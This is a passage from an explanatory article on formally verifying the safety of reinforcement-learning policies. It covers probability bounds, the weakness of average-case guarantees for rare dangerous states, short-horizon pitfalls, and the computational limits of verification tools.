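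The pendulum was the hardest task. The bound was 5.7% over six steps, and the runs took about 70 minutes. Attempts with smaller values of φ or other shapes exceeded the three-hour limit.

The paper's formula for the upper bound on an action's probability needs checking before anyone reuses it. The network converts action scores into probabilities, so an action is most probable when its own score is as high as possible and the others are as low as possible. The bound should therefore use the lowest score, x, of each other action, but the printed formula uses 1 − x. For example, if two actions have fixed scores of 2 and −3, the network chooses the first 99% of the time, but the formula gives an upper bound of 12%. This may only be a misprint, but a program that followed it could certify a dangerous agent as safe.

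### A guarantee that holds only on average

Bacci and Parker's method requires a mathematical model of the environment. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only a map and a simulator. In the running example, a robot delivers a package in a warehouse with forklifts and workers. The map shows how the rooms connect. The agent learns a policy for leaving a room by each exit, together with a simplified model that merges the room's states. A planner then uses the simplified models to choose a route.

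The guarantee depends on how well the simplified model predicts the next abstract state. Delgrange and colleagues define the loss L as

L = E[D(actual probabilities of the next abstract state, predicted probabilities)]

D is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The expectation E averages over states, weighted by how often the agent visits them. The value of a state is the discounted probability of reaching the goal safely from there, so it is between 0 and 1. The paper proves that the average difference between the real and predicted values is at most γL/(1 − γ).

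Because this is an average over visits, it is a weak guarantee for rare states. Suppose the simplified model is perfect except on the 1 step in 10,000 when a person is in the aisle, where it is completely wrong. L is then 0.0001, and with γ = 0.99 the average difference in value is at most about 0.01. To get a limit for the state with the person, an auditor has to divide the average limit by that state's share of visits, which gives 99. This limit is useless because the value can't exceed 1.

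Delgrange and colleagues use the same kind of division to get a limit for the start of an episode. The limit is L/(1 − γ) times the average episode length. In this example, episodes of 1,000 steps give a limit of 10, which is also uninformative.

With γ = 0.99, the loss L has to be below about 0.0101 for the limit on the average difference to be less than 1. The experiments gave much higher upper limits on L, with 95% confidence. These were 0.32 to 0.48 in the video game Doom, depending on the direction of the exit, and 0.48 to 0.78 in a grid world. They therefore guarantee nothing about values, even for common states.

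This is partly because of how the paper estimates L. At each step, the estimate adds 1 minus the probability that the simplified model assigned to what happened next. If a forklift turns left or right with equal probability and the model predicts exactly that, the estimate is 0.5, although the true loss is zero. Even a perfect model would therefore score poorly in a warehouse with a lot of unpredictable movement.

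The simplified models predicted success well in Doom. With 8 enemies at the start, the predicted value was 0.242 and the measured value was 0.234; with 20 enemies, they were 0.087 and 0.069. The predictions were much worse in the grid world, where they were too optimistic in all five settings. In one, the predicted value was 0.434 and the measured value was 0.010. The agent still reached the goal in 70% of those runs, so the model probably underestimated the length of the journey more than the danger. But any optimistic error is a concern for an auditor, and a correct upper bound on risk rules it out.

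The planner can also change which states are rare. During training, the agent starts at random positions in each room, but in use it enters through particular doors. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds in use if training covered every state the agent will keep visiting, but with the loss multiplied by an unspecified constant. If the planner routes the robot past a busy packing station, encounters that occurred in 1 of every 10,000 steps in training could occur in 1 of every 100.

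The paper assumes that the simplified model never merges a state that counts as harmful with one that doesn't. "The robot has hit a person" therefore has its own group, but "a person is ahead" might be merged with other states.

### What a proof leaves out

All these methods require someone to define the harm in advance. If the failure states include falling off the loading dock but not hitting a person, version B could receive a valid proof of safety.

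A proof also covers only what the model of the environment includes. In the car-following task, the lead car always drives at 28 meters per second. The 3.1% bound therefore doesn't apply if the lead car brakes, which is when a driver would most want a guarantee.

The number of steps a bound covers also matters. In one of that task's starting states, the agent's car is 3 meters behind the lead car and traveling at 32 meters per second. The agent can slow down by only 1 meter per second each second, so it needs 4 seconds to match the lead car's speed. It gains 8 meters in that time, so a crash is unavoidable. Yet the bound for this task is 3.1%, which can be correct only if the crash happens after the seventh step.

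Short horizons can hide a rare danger in the same way. Suppose the model includes people, who appear on 1 step in 10,000, and version B hits everyone it meets. Starting from an empty aisle, its probability of a collision is about 0.07% over seven steps and 9.5% over 1,000. An auditor who accepts anything below 1% would approve it on the seven-step check. Including states with a person among the starting states solves this, because the bound has to hold for every starting state, and from those states the collision happens within seven steps.

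Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, identify this as an open problem. Many serious failures come from improbable events over long periods, and they argue that worst-case methods either miss these events or overestimate them too much to be useful.

### How large a system researchers can verify

An auditor can avoid modeling the environment by checking one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues describe a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, and a verifier checks that the network never chooses "forward" for any sensor reading within a certain range. The same check would catch version B if the auditor can specify which readings mean a person is ahead. Tools for these single-step checks are the most mature, but they can't show whether a series of individually acceptable actions ends in a collision.

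Even single-step checks take a lot of computation. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the network's size. The survey compares tools on networks for Cartpole, a moon-landing task and two aircraft tasks. Exactly mapping all the unsafe inputs for one aircraft collision-avoidance network took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method took 12.8 seconds and found 90.8% of the unsafe region. For Cartpole and the moon-landing task, it found about 75%.

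Unlike an upper bound, this kind of approximation can miss unsafe inputs. It lists only inputs known to be unsafe, so a rare danger could be in the missing quarter. An auditor who needs to avoid misses has to use a method that covers at least the whole unsafe region, and accept some false alarms.

There is no agreed record for the largest system covered by a proof over many steps, partly because, as Marzari and colleagues note, the field has no standard benchmarks for such proofs. Bacci and Parker's proofs covered states with two to four variables, networks with two or three hidden layers of at most 64 units each, and 6 to 20 steps. Delgrange and colleagues handled much larger environments, including Doom with images as input and a grid world with 49 rooms, but their guarantee is the weaker one that averages over visits.

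The number of variables is a major obstacle. Dividing each variable's range into 100 intervals gives 10,000 boxes for two variables, 100 million for four and 10^16 for eight. Refinement can avoid most of these boxes when only a small part of the space is near a failure.

Language-model agents are even harder to verify. Their networks, called transformers, use operations that violate the assumptions behind many verification tools, and their actions depend on a history of varying length instead of a fixed list of variables. As of July 2026, Marzari and colleagues considered verifying transformer policies an open problem.
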